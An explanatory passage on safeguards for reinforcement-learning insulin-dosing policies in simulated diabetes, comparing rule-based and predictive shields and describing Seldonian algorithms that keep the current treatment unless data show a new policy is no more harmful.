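The simulator also imposed hard limits on the agents from the start. It rejects any mealtime or correction dose when glucose is below 70, within an hour of the last such dose, or after eight such doses in a day. Lows were still frequent under these rules, because a dose allowed at 120 can push glucose too low two hours later.

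### How much did a shield recover?

A *shield* changes a trained policy's choices during use, without retraining the policy. Kwon and colleagues compared two shields. The rule-based one resembles the safety features of commercial pumps. When glucose is below 70 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates. It also blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling, and forces a correction dose when glucose is above 250 mg/dL, unless at least 2 units of insulin are still active.

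The predictive shield uses a network that adapts its forecasts to each patient's recent data. It pairs each of the policy's most probable doses with every possible meal size and predicts glucose over the next two hours for each pair. If a forecast falls below 80 or rises too high, the shield makes that choice less likely.

The predictive shield is closer to a penalty at the moment of choice than to a block, because it makes an unsafe dose less likely without ruling it out. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of that dose's probability, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a policy has a 90% chance of giving an unsafe dose and a 10% chance of giving a safe one, subtracting 5 reduces the chance of the unsafe dose to about 6%, and subtracting 15 reduces it to about 3 in a million.

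The next table shows detailed results for two of the algorithms in type 1 diabetes. Event rates and time in range do not add up to 100%, so the rates are mainly useful for comparison.

| Algorithm and shield | In range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 82% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO, rule-based | 83% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, predictive | 87% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
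| PPO-Lag, no shield | 79% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag, rule-based | 73% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag, predictive | 86% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

In this group, CPO met both safety thresholds without a shield, although it missed them on average across all groups. Its rate of low-glucose events was still 12.4%, which is three times the international limit if that rate is roughly the share of readings below 70.

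Kwon and colleagues conclude that the rule-based shield often makes treatment worse because it reduces lows but adds highs, which raises the risk score. But that score uses the Kovatchev function, which penalises a reading of 250 more than one of 54. With CPO, the rule-based shield reduced lows by more than 10 percentage points and increased highs by about 7. Under the clinicians' weights in the Glycemia Risk Index, this would probably be an improvement, even if all the added highs were above 250. A designer concerned mainly with severe lows might reasonably prefer the simple rules.

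The predictive shield gave the better overall balance when the underlying policy was competent. In type 2 diabetes with a pump, it raised time in range from 82% to 95% for CPO and from 80% to 94% for PPO-Lag. In type 1 diabetes, the paper reports an average gain of 6.08 percentage points, but its figures for all eight algorithms average 4.5. The higher number roughly matches the average without CUP and PCPO, which did not benefit. The shield chooses among the policy's own suggestions, so it can do little if all of them are poor. With PCPO, time in range stayed at about 35%.

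Type 2 patients without a pump still had many low-glucose events with the predictive shield. It reduced the rate from 17.4% to 9.4% for PPO-Lag and from 20.8% to 14.0% for TRPO-Lag, while the rule-based shield brought both below 5%.

The predictive shield has a mathematical guarantee, but it depends on how accurate the glucose forecasts are. For example, if the network has at least a 95% chance of never overestimating glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the two-hour forecast, then any dose with a forecast that stays above 80 has at least a 95% chance of keeping true glucose above 70. In a separate test of the forecasts, however, the average error in type 1 diabetes was 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. With errors that large, a margin of 10 offers much less protection than the example suggests. The guarantee also covers only two hours, although insulin can work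 for up to five.

Patients may also ignore the advice. When virtual patients followed only half of the recommendations, PPO-Lag's time in range with the shield, averaged across all three types of diabetes, fell from 84% to 81%. The drop is small, but for each level of compliance the researchers used the shield strength that gave the best time in range, which a real system would not know in advance.

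### Testing a new policy on the patient's own data

Shields and simulators can both make wrong predictions for a particular patient. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) proposes a different safeguard, which is to keep the current treatment unless the data give good evidence that a new policy is no more harmful. It calls algorithms that do this *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Thomas, Luo and Ma, who derived the bound on penalties, are a different group.

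The user defines a measure of harm and a tolerated error rate δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

P(new policy's expected harm ≤ current policy's expected harm) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the data sets the algorithm might receive. If δ is 5%, it should return a more harmful policy for at most one data set in twenty. The user needs to know how to recognise harm in a day's record, but not how much harm any policy causes.

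Statistical tests turn the data into a decision. Suppose a new policy appears to reduce time below 70 by 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence bound is then

−0.5 + 1.65 × 0.4 = +0.16

so the new policy might still increase time low, and the algorithm keeps the old one. Four times as much data would halve the standard error. The bound would become −0.17, and the new policy would pass.

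Thomas and colleagues tested this on simulated type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and they measured harm by how much hypoglycemia occurred in a day. Across 200 trials, a standard algorithm often returned policies that increased hypoglycemia, even though its reward penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

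Part of the difference comes from the option to leave the policy unchanged. The standard algorithm always returned a changed one, however little data it had. An algorithm that never changed the policy would also have a perfect safety record, so the improvement within six months is more informative than the absence of failures. Two hundred trials without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

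The guarantee compares the new policy only with the current one. If a patient's present treatment causes frequent lows, a policy that causes just as many can pass the test. The test also assumes that the patient's response to insulin stays the same, which is doubtful over six months for a growing child.

Rare disasters are the hardest case because one patient's records are too short to show that such events are rare enough. Even if a new policy were tested directly on the patient, it would take more than eight years without a death to show with 95% confidence that fatal lows occur on at most one day in 1,000.
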